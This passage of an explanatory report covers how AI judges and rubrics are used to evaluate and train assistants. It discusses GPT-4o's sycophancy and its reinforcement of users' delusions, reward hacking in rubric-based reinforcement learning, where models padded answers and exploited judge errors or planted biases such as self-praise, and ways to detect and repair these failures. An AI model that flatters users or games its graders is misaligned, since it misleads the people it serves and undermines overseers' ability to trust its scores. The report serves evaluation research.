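After the withdrawal, OpenAI said it would add sycophancy tests to its release process and treat behaviour problems, including personality and deception, as reasons to block a release. It committed to acting on experts' impressions even when A/B tests looked good. It also planned to let some users volunteer for early trials and to publish known limitations with each update. The new tests address one missing criterion, while acting on experts' impressions could help with faults that nobody has yet defined.

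OpenAI's *GPT-5 System Card* (2025) reports a large reduction in sycophancy. On a fixed set of messages, GPT-4o had a sycophancy score of 0.145, while its successor, the main GPT-5 model, scored 0.052. Because OpenAI had used a sycophancy score as a reward in training, an improvement on a similar score is limited evidence of a broader change. Early measurements on real conversations are more informative. They show that the share of sycophantic responses fell by 69% among free users and 75% among paying ones.

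Independent researchers also found an improvement, but a smaller one on some measures. In *LLM Spirals of Delusion*, Kirgis, Hawriluk and colleagues (2026) tested both models in 20-turn conversations with another AI model, which played a user with conspiratorial or delusional ideas. Two research assistants graded each reply. In the ordinary ChatGPT interface, GPT-4o showed three times as much harmful behaviour, including sycophancy, escalation and reinforcement of delusions, as GPT-5. GPT-5 was still sycophantic and rarely challenged the user.

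The same study suggests another way a release review could miss a fault. Most researchers test models through an API, an interface for software, because this is easier to automate. GPT-4o showed nearly twice as much harmful behaviour through the API as in ChatGPT, while GPT-5 did slightly better through the API. A company that tested only one version of the product could misjudge what its users receive.

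In *DelusionEval*, Moore, Mock and colleagues (2026) used real conversations from 18 people who reported psychological harm linked to chatbots. They gave each model the earlier messages and had an AI judge classify its next reply. GPT-4o's replies were sycophantic in 35.5% of cases, compared with about 21% for the later GPT-5.4. This improvement only returned sycophancy to roughly the level of GPT-4 Turbo, which came before GPT-4o. The share of replies that encouraged delusions fell much further, from 50.3% to 15.6%. The researchers had selected conversations that contained harmful behaviour, so these percentages do not describe ordinary use.

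More recent results are also favourable. Transluce, a non-profit laboratory, found that GPT-5.6 Sol was less likely to reinforce possible delusions or encourage unhealthy dependence, according to Digital Trends' *ChatGPT’s yes-man era may finally be coming to an end*, which summarises a Wall Street Journal report. By then, OpenAI had removed GPT-4o from ChatGPT, on 13 February 2026 according to Telecinco's *OpenAI apaga ChatGPT 4-o, su modelo más polémico por ser 'complaciente'* (2026), although developers could still use it through the API.

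OpenAI's checks had gaps besides sycophancy. OpenAI's *Addendum to GPT-5 System Card*, published with an update in October 2025, introduces further tests, including one for emotional reliance on the chatbot. All these tests measure properties that OpenAI has learned to measure, so the results are little evidence of whether an expert's unexplained doubts would now stop an update with some other fault.

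Moore and colleagues warn on their project's Stanford University website that a good result on their test is not evidence that a model is clinically safe, because the test leaves out other kinds of psychological harm. Conversation length also affects results for the harms it includes. When the researchers added 350 earlier messages, the rate at which a model failed to discourage self-harm in users with suicidal thoughts rose from 30.0% to 41.1%. A release test that used only short conversations would have missed that increase, even with a criterion for this failure.

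## What happens when outputs are selected or models trained to pass the rubric

So far, the benefits assistant has written one answer to each question, and nothing has pushed it towards answers that score well. Once the agency uses the score to choose between drafts or to train the assistant, it favours high-scoring answers, including those that score well only because the judge made an error or the rubric omits something.

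### Retries

The mildest form of selection is a retry. Suppose that on questions about irregular income, which are harder than average, each draft has a 60% chance of being good and passing and a 5% chance of being bad but passing. The remaining 35% of drafts fail. With one attempt, the agency releases bad answers to 5% of these requests. If the assistant can write up to three independent drafts and the agency releases the first that passes, the share is:

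0.05 × (1 + 0.35 + 0.35²) = 0.0736

About 7.4% of requests now get a bad answer, because the assistant writes a second draft for 35% of them and a third for about 12%, and each new draft is another chance for a bad answer to pass. The share of requests that get a good answer also rises, from 60% to 88%, so the retries may be worthwhile. But 7.7% of released answers are bad (0.05 ÷ 0.65) however many drafts the assistant is allowed, so retries don't make a released answer more reliable. *The Limits of Inference Scaling Through Resampling* (Stroebl, Kapoor and Narayanan, 2024) shows that this kind of error limits the accuracy of retries however much computing power a team uses.

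The calculation is too favourable if some questions are harder than others, because the hard ones fail more often and make up more of each later round. Suppose four-fifths of the questions are fairly easy, with a 74% chance of a good draft that passes and a 2% chance of a bad one that passes. For the rest, the chances are 4% and 17%. The averages are still 60% and 5%, but the results for 10,000 requests get worse with each attempt:

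| Attempt | Good answers released | Bad answers released | Bad share of this attempt's releases |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | 6,000 | 500 | 8% |
| Second | 1,484 | 307 | 17% |
| Third | 391 | 221 | 36% |
| Fourth | 121 | 170 | 58% |

With three attempts, 10.3% of requests now get bad answers, and a fourth would add more bad answers than good ones. In experiments on programming tasks, Stroebl and colleagues found that the best number of attempts was often below ten, because beyond that number the harm from wrong answers that passed outweighed the benefit of more right ones.

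These rates still need to be measured when the assistant improves. *Sample, Mix, or Verify?* (2026) reports that wrong outputs from stronger models pass fixed checks more often than those from weaker models. Adding judges can also make a wrong answer more likely to pass if the judges miss the same errors.

### Choosing the highest score, or revising on feedback

The agency could instead have the assistant write three drafts of every answer and release the one with the highest score. If good drafts always score higher than bad ones, the agency releases a bad answer only when some draft passes but no good one does, which happens for 2.1% of requests (0.4³ − 0.35³). But if the bad drafts that pass score higher than the good ones, the agency releases a bad answer whenever at least one of the three drafts is bad and passes. That happens for 14% of requests (1 − 0.95³), about twice the share with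 retries, and for 40% with ten drafts.

Bad drafts could score higher because of a flaw in the judge or in the rubric. A judge that favours length may give its top score to a padded answer with a mistake in it. The rubric may award points for each document listed without deducting any for documents the applicant doesn't need.

Revision based on the judge's feedback can also do worse than independent retries. The feedback identifies the failed criteria, so the assistant can change just enough to pass, for example by adding a citation that does not support its claim. If an independent draft has a 5% chance of being bad but still passing, and feedback raises that chance to 20% for a revision, then 12% of requests end with a bad answer when one revision is allowed, compared with 6.8% when one independent retry is allowed.

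Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, showed a small language model the rubric for each medical question before it answered. Its average score rose from 0.25 to 0.75 without any training, even though three strong judges had to agree that a criterion was met. The answers met more of the criteria, but the score alone can't establish that they were better overall.

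### Theories of incomplete measures

Economists have studied a similar problem in the pay of human workers. In *Multitask Principal-Agent Analyses*, Holmstrom and Milgrom (1991) consider a worker with several tasks, only some of which the employer can measure. Paying for measured results makes people work harder but moves their effort away from the unmeasured tasks. The paper's example is a bonus for teachers based on test scores, which critics argued would lead teachers to neglect curiosity, creative thinking and writing in order to teach the basic skills tested.

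Suppose the employer can measure one task perfectly and the other not at all. As long as the worker does some of both, the paper's formula for the best reward on the measured task reduces to:

reward = B₁ − B₂ × d

Here B₁ is the value of an additional hour on the measured task, B₂ the value of an hour on the unmeasured one, and d the number of unmeasured hours that each additional measured hour displaces. If an hour of test preparation is worth 10 and displaces an hour of other teaching worth 8, the best reward is 2. If the displaced hour is worth 12, the school should not reward test scores at all. But if the two kinds of teaching make each other easier, d is negative and the best reward is higher than 10.

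Holmstrom and Milgrom use the same reasoning to explain why home remodelling contracts rarely include a bonus for finishing on time, although the date is easy to measure. In their model, the best contract pays a fixed amount, assuming that the builder will do a reasonable amount of work without a bonus, that time spent on speed is taken from care, and that a job done without any care is worthless.

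Space, rather than fatigue, limits what an AI model can include in an answer. If the agency allows 150 words, the assistant may add a sentence naming another document, which earns points, and leave out the application deadline, which earns none. Without a word limit, both fit, so the assistant may leave out little, but it can also gain points by padding.

*Consequences of Misaligned AI* (Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell, 2021) proves more general results for an AI system that optimises an incomplete objective. In the paper's model, people value several properties of the world, but the objective includes only some of them. All the properties draw on the same limited resources.

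One of their examples is a system that recommends content. Its designers care about advertising revenue, engagement quality, content diversity and community well-being, but include only the first two in the objective. The true value is the sum of all four, and the sum of their squares cannot exceed 100. Suppose each property starts at 3, for a true value of 12, and none can fall below zero. The system can first raise revenue and engagement quality to 6.4 each without changing the other two, which brings the true value to 18.8. After that, it can raise them only by reducing diversity and well-being. It ends with revenue and engagement quality at about 7.1 each and the other two at zero, so the true value falls to 14.1 even though the objective has kept rising.

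The first theorem is that if the system settles at a final state, every omitted property is at its minimum. Otherwise the system could reduce an omitted property a little further and use the freed resources to raise one that counts. In the example, the final total is still higher than the starting one because nothing could fall below zero. The second theorem is that if an omitted property can fall much further, the true value can end up below any chosen level.

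That result needs strong assumptions. A large enough change in any direction must be either impossible or harmful, an omitted property must be able to fall far enough to outweigh all the gains, and the system must raise its objective as high as possible. Three retries fall far short of this last condition, though long training comes closer. The harm from a missing deadline is also limited, so the theorem does not predict unlimited losses from it. The theorem is more relevant to a rubric that does not check for dangerous advice.

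Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell also examine two remedies. One is to prevent the system from changing the omitted properties, which is difficult when nobody has listed them. The other is to update the objective regularly so that it includes the properties that matter most at the time. Regular updates guarantee improvement for small changes if the system doesn't waste resources, but people must make each update before the system has changed too much. A rubric that was adequate for one version of an assistant may therefore be inadequate after another round of training.

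### Training with a weak and a strong judge

In reinforcement learning, a model writes several answers to each question, a judge scores them, and training makes answers like the high-scoring ones more likely. Over thousands of questions, a feature the judge wrongly rewards can spread to most of the model's answers. When the score rises this way but quality does not, researchers call it reward hacking.

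Mahmoud and colleagues designed their study to separate judge error from faults in the rubric. They trained Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, a small open model, on about 12,500 medical questions and, in separate runs, on about 19,800 science questions. Each question had its own automatically generated rubric. They ran the training once with a weak judge, GPT-4o-mini, and once with a stronger one, GPT-OSS-120B. They then used a panel of GPT-5.4, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.6 to check the results.

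To find judge errors, they had the panel apply the same rubric to the same answers as the training judge. To find faults in the rubric, they compared the panel's preferences with and without the rubric.

Their measure of judge error is the exploitation rate, which they calculated every 25 training steps:

exploitation rate = weight of newly credited criteria that all three panel judges reject ÷ weight of all newly credited criteria

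A criterion is newly credited if the training judge marks the model's current answer as meeting it but failed the model's answer on it 25 steps earlier. The measure therefore focuses on what training has just changed.

| Training judge | Medical questions | Science questions |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | Rose from 39% to 65% | Rose from 63% to 75% |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 15% to 21%, no upward trend | 19% to 28%, no upward trend |

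By the end of the medical run with the weak judge, almost two-thirds of the apparent new successes were ones that no panel judge confirmed. Before training, this judge had agreed with the panel's majority on 83% of the medical criteria, which might have seemed acceptable. Larger models had the same problem: with 14 billion and 32 billion parameters instead of 7 billion, the share of unconfirmed new successes also started near 39% and rose by about 25 points.

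Some of the errors attributed to GPT-OSS-120B may be the panel's, because on a separate set of answers it matched human experts about as well as the panel members did. HealthBench, which the researchers did not use in training, provides another check. The score of the model trained with the weak judge rose from 0.214 to 0.293 by step 200, then slipped to 0.277 by step 450. With the strong judge, the score reached 0.316 by step 450.

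### How the judges failed

The researchers collected 53,447 cases in which a training judge credited a criterion and all three panel judges rejected it. They used other AI models to sort these errors into three kinds:

| Kind of error | Share | Example for the benefits rubric |
|---|---|---|
| Accepting part of a criterion | 36.0% | The criterion requires the deadline and the address, and the answer gives only the deadline |
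| Treating something implied as stated | 34.6% | The criterion requires a warning that late claims fail, and the answer only says to apply soon |
| Matching too loosely | 29.4% | The criterion requires the income limit for renters, and the answer gives the one for homeowners |

The weak judge made about seven times as many errors as the strong one, but the proportions of the three kinds of error were nearly the same for both. Those proportions also hardly changed during training or between medicine and science. An agency can therefore look for these errors in a few hundred verdicts before any training begins. Splitting a compound criterion into two should prevent some errors of the first kind, because the judge then has to give a verdict on each part.

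Checking every stage of training with a panel of three frontier models is expensive, so Mahmoud and colleagues also developed a signal that needs no judge. They have the model answer with the rubric in view, then calculate the probability it assigns to those answers with and without the rubric. The gap between the two probabilities narrows as the model learns to meet the criteria without seeing them. In all four main runs, the signal followed the panel's scores closely (correlations of 0.91 to 0.97) and reached its best point within 100 steps of the panel's. The weak judge's scores kept rising almost to the end of training, so they didn't indicate when to stop. However, the signal measures progress towards meeting the rubric, so it can keep improving even when the rubric is incomplete.

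### Better scores, worse answers

The medical run with the strong judge shows what can happen when judge error is fairly low. The panel of three judges compared the trained model's answers with those of the base model, the same model before training. With the rubric, the panel preferred the trained model on 85.8% of the questions. Without it, the panel preferred the base model on 78.4%. Excluding ties, the panel switched from preferring the trained model with the rubric to preferring the base model without it on 304 of 432 questions.

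The judges also rated the answers without the rubric, on a scale from 1 to 7. The table gives their average ratings for the medical test questions and for HealthBench.

| Quality | Medical questions: base model | Medical questions: trained model | HealthBench: base model | HealthBench: trained model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Completeness | 4.56 | 5.63 | 4.60 | 5.44 |
| Factual correctness | 4.85 | 4.00 | 4.78 | 4.36 |
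| Concision | 5.71 | 2.80 | 5.42 | 4.04 |
| Relevance | 5.91 | 4.82 | 5.82 | 5.56 |
| Safety | 5.76 | 5.61 | 5.11 | 5.14 |
| Overall | 4.91 | 3.89 | 4.64 | 4.41 |

On the medical questions, only completeness improved, likely because the rubrics mostly rewarded answers for what they included. The researchers divided 12,956 criteria into two main types. Presence-based criteria, which reward an answer for containing something such as three symptoms, a disclaimer or a heading, carried 90.2% of the weight. Absence-based criteria, which cover faults an answer should avoid, such as false statements or invented requirements, carried 8.6%. The remaining weight belonged to unclassified criteria.

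Training raised the share of presence-based criteria met from 27.6% to 42.5%, while the share of absence-based criteria met fell slightly, from 51.6% to 49.6%. The average answer grew from 2,086 to 5,778 characters. When the model's answer to a given question met more presence-based criteria, it also tended to contain more factual claims and more false ones. The proportion of false claims did not rise with the number of presence-based criteria met, so the answers seem to have gained errors mainly because they made more claims.

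It is easier to list what an answer should contain than all the ways it could go wrong. The benefits agency can quickly write criteria that check whether something is present, such as "names the documents the applicant needs" or "states the application deadline", but it would struggle to anticipate every irrelevant or misleading sentence. If it responds to each omission by adding another thing to mention, it may push its assistant towards longer answers.

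Mahmoud and colleagues call this evidence correlational. They did not train a model on rubrics with more absence-based weight to see whether its answers stayed short and accurate. On HealthBench, where 22.5% of the weight is absence-based, overall quality fell much less. This is consistent with their explanation, but HealthBench's questions and rubrics differ in other ways too. They also ran each configuration only once.

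The rubric-free judges also had some guidance. Their instructions named the qualities in the table and told them to rate a long list with several errors below a shorter answer with none. The scale for factual correctness counted errors instead of measuring their proportion. Both choices favour short answers, so the 78.4% might have been lower if the judges had simply been asked which answer was better. The instructions are reasonable for medical advice, where each false claim can do harm, but a comparison by doctors would be stronger evidence.

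A stronger training judge still reduced the fall in overall quality, from 2.26 points to 0.95 in medicine and from 1.65 to 0.31 in science. The science run with the strong judge was the best of the four runs, but even there the trained model won only 37.6% of rubric-free comparisons with its base model.

### Judges with known biases

In ordinary training, researchers can't be sure which of a judge's biases caused a change. Wang, Hao and colleagues (2026), in *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, solve this by adding a bias themselves. Their system, CHERRL, adds a bonus to an ordinary judge's score whenever an answer has a chosen feature:

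training score = ordinary score + 0.5 × bonus

The bonus is 1 if the feature is present and 0 otherwise. The researchers tested four features: particular words, phrases of blessing, praise for the answer itself and a particular format. They trained Qwen3-4B with each feature on two sets of tasks, one for following instructions and one based on HealthBench.

In six of the eight runs, the model learned to exploit the bonus, and the training score kept rising while the ordinary score levelled off or fell. The exploitation began as early as step 68 for phrases of blessing in health answers and as late as step 478 for self-praise in the instruction tasks. It began sooner when the feature was already common in good answers, perhaps because training reinforced the two together. Good medical advice often ends with a kind phrase, so a bias towards such phrases could be harder to notice at first.

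Training without an added bias raised the model's HealthBench score from 42.8 to 47.4. With the bonus for self-praise, the score fell to 36.1, below its level before training. With the bonus for phrases of blessing, it was 43.2, so most of the gain was lost.

Wang and colleagues also built an AI agent that searches training records for the point where exploitation begins. It receives the questions, answers, rubrics and total scores, but not the separate bonus. The best version compared early answers with late ones and found the starting point in all six runs, with an average error of 20 training steps. Simpler monitors that examined each step separately missed it in three runs. An agency could make a similar comparison by checking which phrases or formats have become more common in its highest-scoring answers.

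CHERRL concerns judge error, because the added bonus rewards something the rubric does not ask for. The experiments can't show how a model changes when the rubric itself is incomplete. The researchers also chose the biases and their strength, so six runs out of eight is not an estimate of how often exploitation occurs elsewhere.

### Leaving out criteria at random

*Rubric Dropout* (Yang, Guo and colleagues, 2026) tested a way to make a rubric harder to exploit. At each training step, the method removes a random part of each rubric before calculating the score. All answers to the same question are scored on the same remaining criteria, so they are still comparable. For example, an opening summary that always satisfies "is well organised" earns credit only when that criterion remains, so training reinforces it less consistently.

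The researchers trained Qwen3 models with 1.7 to 8 billion parameters, using GPT-4o-mini as the training judge. Every 20 steps, they tested the models on new questions with different rubrics, and both GPT-4o-mini and a stronger judge, Claude Sonnet 4.6, scored the answers. Without dropout, the stronger judge's score for the largest model on difficult HealthBench questions peaked at 31.2% around step 240 and then declined, while the training judge's score kept rising, to 72%.

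Dropout reduced the decline. The table gives the stronger judge's scores for the largest model, averaged over steps 400 to 600.

| Criteria removed at each step | Medical: best score | Medical: later average | Science: best score | Science: later average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 31.2% | 28.2% | 67.5% | 50.4% |
| About 30% | 30.9% | 29.2% | 69.4% | 56.8% |
| About 50% | 31.5% | 30.1% | 69.8% | 57.4% |

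The best scores with and without dropout differ little, so dropout mainly helps when training continues for too long. A team that regularly checks the model with a stronger judge could get much of the same benefit by stopping training near the peak score. Removing 60% of the medical criteria lowered the later average to 27.7%, below the result without dropout, possibly because the remaining criteria covered too little of what makes an answer good.

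Many rubrics repeat a requirement in different words, which weakens the method. If three criteria all reward a tidy structure and each has a 50% chance of removal, all three are removed together only 12.5% of the time. Yang and colleagues therefore also tried removing similar criteria as a block. This raised the stronger judge's later average by a further 0.8 to 2.8 points, depending on the subject and model size. Almost all the comparisons rest on a single training run, so the smaller differences may be due to chance.

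Dropout mainly addresses judge error, and does so only partly. In the largest model's medical run, the share of criteria that the training judge credited and the stronger judge rejected fell from 40.4% to 37.2% when the researchers removed half the criteria at each step. Dropout may also keep a model from relying too heavily on a few criteria, which would explain why dropout did better under unfamiliar rubrics. It can't fill a gap in the rubric, because if no criterion mentions the application deadline, no random selection of those criteria will mention it either.

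## Finding and adding missing criteria

The benefits agency can add the deadline to its rubric only after somebody notices it is missing. Better planning helps, but people often work out what they want by looking at outputs.

Shankar, Zamfirescu-Pereira and colleagues observed this in *Who Validates the Validators?* (2024). They gave nine practitioners EvalGen, a tool that suggests criteria, asks the user to mark some outputs as good or bad, and picks automatic checks that agree with those marks. The outputs were lists of the well-known people and organisations that a model had found in 100 tweets.

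Five of the nine participants wanted to add criteria when they saw a new kind of bad output, and the same five reinterpreted criteria they already had. Two of them first required every extracted name to be a proper noun, then decided it was enough if most were. Another participant, unsure how to treat names that appeared as hashtags, said, "I think it's hard to know until you see it."

Shankar and colleagues call this criteria drift. People need criteria to grade outputs, but they find out what their criteria are by grading. The researchers doubt that more time would settle the criteria, since a new model or prompt produces new kinds of output. Their study can't confirm this, because participants had at most 40 minutes and the researchers did not follow anyone into deployment.

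Later studies also found that criteria change, though not always for the better. *Designing Staged Evaluation Workflows for LLMs* (2024) describes people refining and adding criteria after seeing outputs, but raises the possibility that they may have overfitted the criteria to peculiarities of those outputs. In *Key Considerations for Domain Expert Involvement in LLM Design and Evaluation* (2026), experts made their criteria more descriptive during review and found disagreements with the AI judge when they compared its scores with a chatbot's answers. The evaluators in *Plausibility as Failure* (2025) became more familiar with their criteria over two rounds but not necessarily more accurate, and they sometimes valued length and apparent effort above factual accuracy. The agency should therefore test a proposed criterion on answers that nobody read while writing it.

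### Comparing answers without the rubric

The agency can ask reviewers to choose the better of two answers to the same question without seeing the rubric, then compare their choices with the scores. A similar comparison exposed the fall in quality in Mahmoud and colleagues' medical training run. The most useful pairs are those in which both answers get the same score but reviewers agree that one is better.

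*When Rubrics Do Not Decide* (2026) describes a more systematic version, which looks for weights on the existing criteria that would reproduce a person's choices. The weights must each be at least 0.01 and add up to 1. Suppose two answers meet exactly the same criteria, but a reviewer prefers the one that gives the application deadline. No set of weights can reproduce that choice, so either the reviewer made a mistake or the rubric leaves something out.

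This method requires reviewers to read two answers for each verdict, and many pairs reveal no missing criterion. About 2.1% of the answers that meet every criterion lack the deadline. If the assistant's drafts are independent, only about four in 100 pairs contain one answer with the deadline and one without. If the assistant never gives the deadline for a particular benefit, both answers lack it and comparing them can't expose the omission. People may also prefer an answer because it flatters them, so a preference still needs an explanation before it becomes a criterion.

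### Objections, complaints and planted faults

Reviewers can also read single answers without the rubric and write down anything they think is wrong. An audit of 300 released answers would include about six whose only fault is the missing deadline. If reviewers notice half of these omissions, the chance that at least one appears in their comments is about 96%. If they notice only one in ten, the chance is 46%. The reading takes no longer than the agency's existing audit, but someone also has to sort the comments. The review queue is another source of such answers, with 20 each day that lack only the deadline.

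This check can easily miss rare faults. If an omission affects ten released answers a day, a sample of 300 has only about a 30% chance of containing at least one of them.

When a reviewer objects to one answer, the agency has to decide how widely the objection applies. *ValiAssist* (2026), which describes a tool for checking AI feedback on students' programs, found that instructors hesitated to apply a new criterion widely because they couldn't tell whether it would work beyond the first case. The tool therefore shows which conditions each text met and highlights the words that matched. Before using a new criterion, the agency could similarly run a draft of it over a few hundred stored answers and read the matches.

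Complaints are easy to collect, but people who never learn of the mistake won't complain, and the complaints that do come arrive late. If the first complaint about a missed deadline comes after 30 days, the assistant will have given 6,000 answers with the same fault by then. The agency could also check what share of the assistant's users submit late claims, an outcome that doesn't depend on the rubric. But people who are already running late may be more likely to use the assistant, so a high rate would not prove that its answers caused the delay.

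Deliberately flawed answers can expose a gap in the rubric before anyone is harmed. The agency takes an answer that its caseworkers consider good, removes the deadline and has the judge score it again. If the score stays at 1.00, the rubric doesn't check for the deadline. The agency could repeat this for every sentence, removing one at a time. Twenty good answers of eight sentences each give 160 shortened versions, which an AI judge can score cheaply. A caseworker then reviews the deletions that left the score unchanged and decides which ones matter. This method can't reveal missing criteria for information that the original answers lacked.

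If the agency designs each fault to break an existing criterion, the test is good for finding the judge's errors but can't reveal a missing criterion. *MBABench-2.0* (2026), which tests agents that build financial spreadsheets, uses this design, with one clean and one broken example for each of 109 criteria and three runs of the judge on all 218. *ARE-bench* (2026), which tests agents on research tasks, also uses flawed outputs that aren't based on a particular criterion. An empty submission should score near zero, and a fabricated one that looks complete should score clearly below genuine attempts. When an agent passes every criterion, the system that builds the rubric checks again whether the rubric is complete and strict enough.

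### Criteria from pairs of answers

AI models can do parts of this search. *Online Rubrics Elicitation from Pairwise Comparisons* (Rezaei, Vacareanu and colleagues, 2025) adds criteria to a rubric while a model is being trained on it. At each training step, the current model and an earlier version each write eight answers to a question. Another model, o3-mini, compares the answers in pairs, lists differences that the rubric doesn't cover, and turns the important ones into weighted criteria. It then removes duplicates, leaving about eight new criteria. The judge scores the answers on the old and new criteria together.

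In one example, a question asks how to test for carbon dioxide, and the rubric rewards any answer that says limewater turns milky. Two answers say this and get full marks, although one adds an irrelevant detail about solubility. Comparing the two answers can produce a criterion against unnecessary detail and another that rewards saying the reaction is specific to carbon dioxide.

The researchers trained Qwen-2.5-7B-Instruct with several kinds of feedback. The first column below shows its win rate against a reference model on general instructions. The other columns show its accuracy on science and maths questions after a separate training run.

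| Feedback during training | General instructions (AlpacaEval) | Science (GPQA-Diamond) | Maths (GSM8K) |
|---|---|---|---|
| No further training | 30.0% | 34.7% | 79.2% |
| Overall score, no rubric | 42.2% | 34.5% | 79.1% |
| Human-written rubrics | 46.4% | 36.2% | 79.9% |
| Human-written rubrics plus criteria from single answers | 48.1% | 33.6% | 78.3% |
| Human-written rubrics plus criteria from pairs | 55.0% | 38.1% | 80.5% |

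Criteria from pairs gave the best results in all three columns. But after a correction for answer length, their win rate on general instructions was only 2.4 points higher than that of human-written rubrics (30.4% versus 28.0%), so much of the apparent gain may have come from longer answers.

### Searching for gaps and repairing them

Tkachenko, Goh and colleagues (2026), in *Rubricon*, build a rubric before any training or scoring begins. Their method needs example answers from a stronger and a weaker model. For each criterion it calculates:

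edge = share of the stronger model's answers that pass − share of the weaker model's answers that pass

If 80% of the stronger model's answers state the deadline and 30% of the weaker model's do, the edge is 0.5. The method drafts five rubrics, keeps the one with the highest average edge, and then looks for missing criteria in four ways before removing bad criteria.

To test the generated rubric, the researchers ranked answers from eight other models with it and again with a rubric written by experts. The table gives the average correlation between the two rankings across four benchmarks, where 1 means the same order and 0 means no relationship.

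| Step | What happens | Correlation | Average number of criteria |
|---|---|---|---|
| Select | Keep the best of five drafts | 0.364 | 20.6 |
| Fill gaps | Take useful criteria from the other four drafts | 0.362 | 23.9 |
| Check the prompt | Add criteria for explicit requirements the rubric misses | 0.362 | 24.6 |
| Probe with bad answers | Write a weak answer the rubric may overlook, have a separate reviewer model find its faults, and add criteria for them | 0.388 | 28.3 |
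| Probe with good answers | Write an answer that meets every criterion, have a reviewer model find what it still lacks, and add that | 0.395 | 31.0 |
| Prune | Remove criteria with an edge below −0.10 or that a weak or evasive answer could meet | 0.408 | 26.7 |

Adding more requirements from the drafts and the prompt did not help on average. Most of the improvement came from looking for faults in actual answers and from removing criteria afterwards. A second round raised the correlation to 0.428, against 0.393 for the best competing method. That is still far from agreement with the experts, and Tkachenko and colleagues recommend that experts always review the generated rubrics.

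Judging a criterion by whether the stronger model does better on it can also mislead. If the stronger model tends to write longer answers, it will fail a 150-word limit more often than the weaker one, and the method may delete that criterion even though the agency's users need short answers.

Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Rubric Armor*, treat the rubric as something to attack. Their method, RubricArmor, repeats these steps:

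1. An attacker model writes an answer that should meet every criterion but substantially fail the task, and describes its fault.
2. The judge scores the answer. The attack continues only if it gets full marks.
3. A separate quality judge, which doesn't see the rubric, decides whether the fault is real and serious.
4. A repair model makes a small change to the rubric to detect this fault and similar ones.
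5. The judge checks that the answer now loses marks, and a reviewer model checks that the change hasn't damaged the other criteria.

The process stops after seven rounds, or after three in a row without an accepted change. In one example, an answer correctly names Paris as the capital of France but places it in Asia. The original rubric checks only the capital's name, so the answer gets full marks until the repair adds a check on the location.

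The researchers tested whether the rubrics gave the better of two answers a higher score. Across nine test sets, average accuracy rose from 70.1% for rubrics written in a single step to 77.1%, compared with 74.0% for the best competing method. On one group of tests, the average number of criteria rose only from 4.36 to 4.66, so a team can improve a rubric considerably without making it much longer.

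Writing out the flawed answer was important. When the attacker only described possible faults, average accuracy was 71.7%. On a set of difficult chat questions, accuracy was 69.1%, compared with 74.7% for the unrepaired rubric. Criteria based on imagined faults may penalise good answers.

RubricArmor would help the agency only if the quality judge treated the deadline as important. The same model serves as the attacker, the quality judge and the repairer, so missing information about benefits could affect all three. The agency should at least give them the current rules.

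### Generating criteria and selecting them

*The Coverage Selection Gap* (Karkehabadi, Hassanpour and Banchs, 2026) separates two reasons why a generated rubric may be incomplete. The model may never generate a criterion, or it may generate one that doesn't make the final list. The paper studies due diligence, the checks that lawyers and analysts make before a company buys another or signs a major contract. On four test tasks, GPT-5.6 Sol generated between 336 and 478 candidate criteria from the documents. These included equivalents of 87.6% of the criteria in rubrics written by senior professionals.

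A reviewer can't use 400 criteria, so the researchers ranked them without consulting the professionals' rubrics. The top 60 covered only 34.9% of the professionals' criteria, and the top 200 covered 72.2%. When they used the rubrics to guide the selection, 60 criteria were enough to cover the full 87.6%.

The ranking favoured candidates that closely resembled five others, on the assumption that a requirement the model keeps repeating is probably important. But this can fill the list with versions of the same requirement and leave out an important one that appears only once. Two methods that used a language model to remove candidates worsened the overall balance of relevant and irrelevant criteria. These selection methods failed in the study, but a better one may exist. The study also used only four test tasks, and no human checked GPT-5.6 Sol's decisions about which criteria were equivalent.

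The search for candidates worked better when the model approached the documents in different ways. Going through contracts provision by provision, following names across documents, or starting from stated facts each added between 6 and 10 percentage points. Generating more criteria in the same ways added at most 1.5 points. The agency could therefore have a model go through the benefit regulations one provision at a time. This should produce a criterion for the deadline even if no answer or reviewer has mentioned it.

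Caseworkers could choose the criteria. In one test, Shankar and colleagues chose four criteria for AI-written product descriptions and graded 16 outputs, and EvalGen used those grades to select its checks. These checks caught 73% of the bad descriptions, while a fully automatic system with nine checks caught 49%. Both systems wrongly failed 39% of the good descriptions. On summaries of medical calls, they caught the same share of bad summaries, but EvalGen needed three checks and the automatic system needed five.

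### What another criterion costs

Adding "states the application deadline" to the agency's rubric may not cause any answers to fail. If the rubric already has ten criteria and all eleven are weighted equally, an answer that lacks only the deadline scores 10 ÷ 11 = 0.91, still above the pass mark of 0.85. To make that answer fail, the new criterion has to be a veto or carry more weight.

Suppose the agency makes it a veto, and the judge detects 90% of missing deadlines but wrongly reports one in 2% of sound answers. The veto would stop 162 of the 180 answers a day that lack only the deadline and now go out unread, along with about 167 of the 8,370 sound answers that the agency now releases. The 329 extra reviews would take about 16 hours and cost €1,645, but at €200 per defect they would prevent €32,400 of harm if reviewers catch every missing date. A criterion for a trivial fault could easily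 cost more than it saves.

The criterion must also specify when it applies. If 4,000 of the day's questions are unrelated to making a claim, a judge applying the criterion literally would fail almost all of the answers to them for not stating a deadline.

Each added criterion also reduces the weight of the others, as in the example of the man told to put off paying his rent. If it overlaps with an existing criterion, a response can lose points twice for one omission, as in the haemophilia rubric, or gain points twice for one sentence.

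A judge may not apply the new wording. *Judging LLM-as-a-Judge* (2026) reversed the meaning of criteria for 1,000 HealthBench conversations and left the answers unchanged, so the verdicts should have reversed too. They stayed the same in 83.2% of cases with the open model Gemma and 67.8% with LLaMA, also an open model. Another model wrote the reversed criteria, and a few may have been faulty despite a manual check. The agency should still test whether its judge gives different verdicts on answers with and without a deadline.

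Some evidence suggests that bad criteria can be worse than no rubric. In training runs by Rezaei and colleagues, human-written rubrics with criteria added from single answers led to lower accuracy in science and maths than an overall score without a rubric, and the model did slightly worse than before training. But the differences are only about a point, and on general instructions the same kind of feedback did better than an overall score. The results also concern training, so they don't show that a judge with a poor rubric would make worse decisions about individual answers than a judge with none.

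### Revising the rubric

Someone at the agency should be responsible for changing the rubric. A revision could go through these steps:

1. Write the criterion, including when it applies, and test it on pairs of answers that differ only in that respect. Then try it on stored answers that played no part in writing it. Remove or merge any criteria it duplicates.
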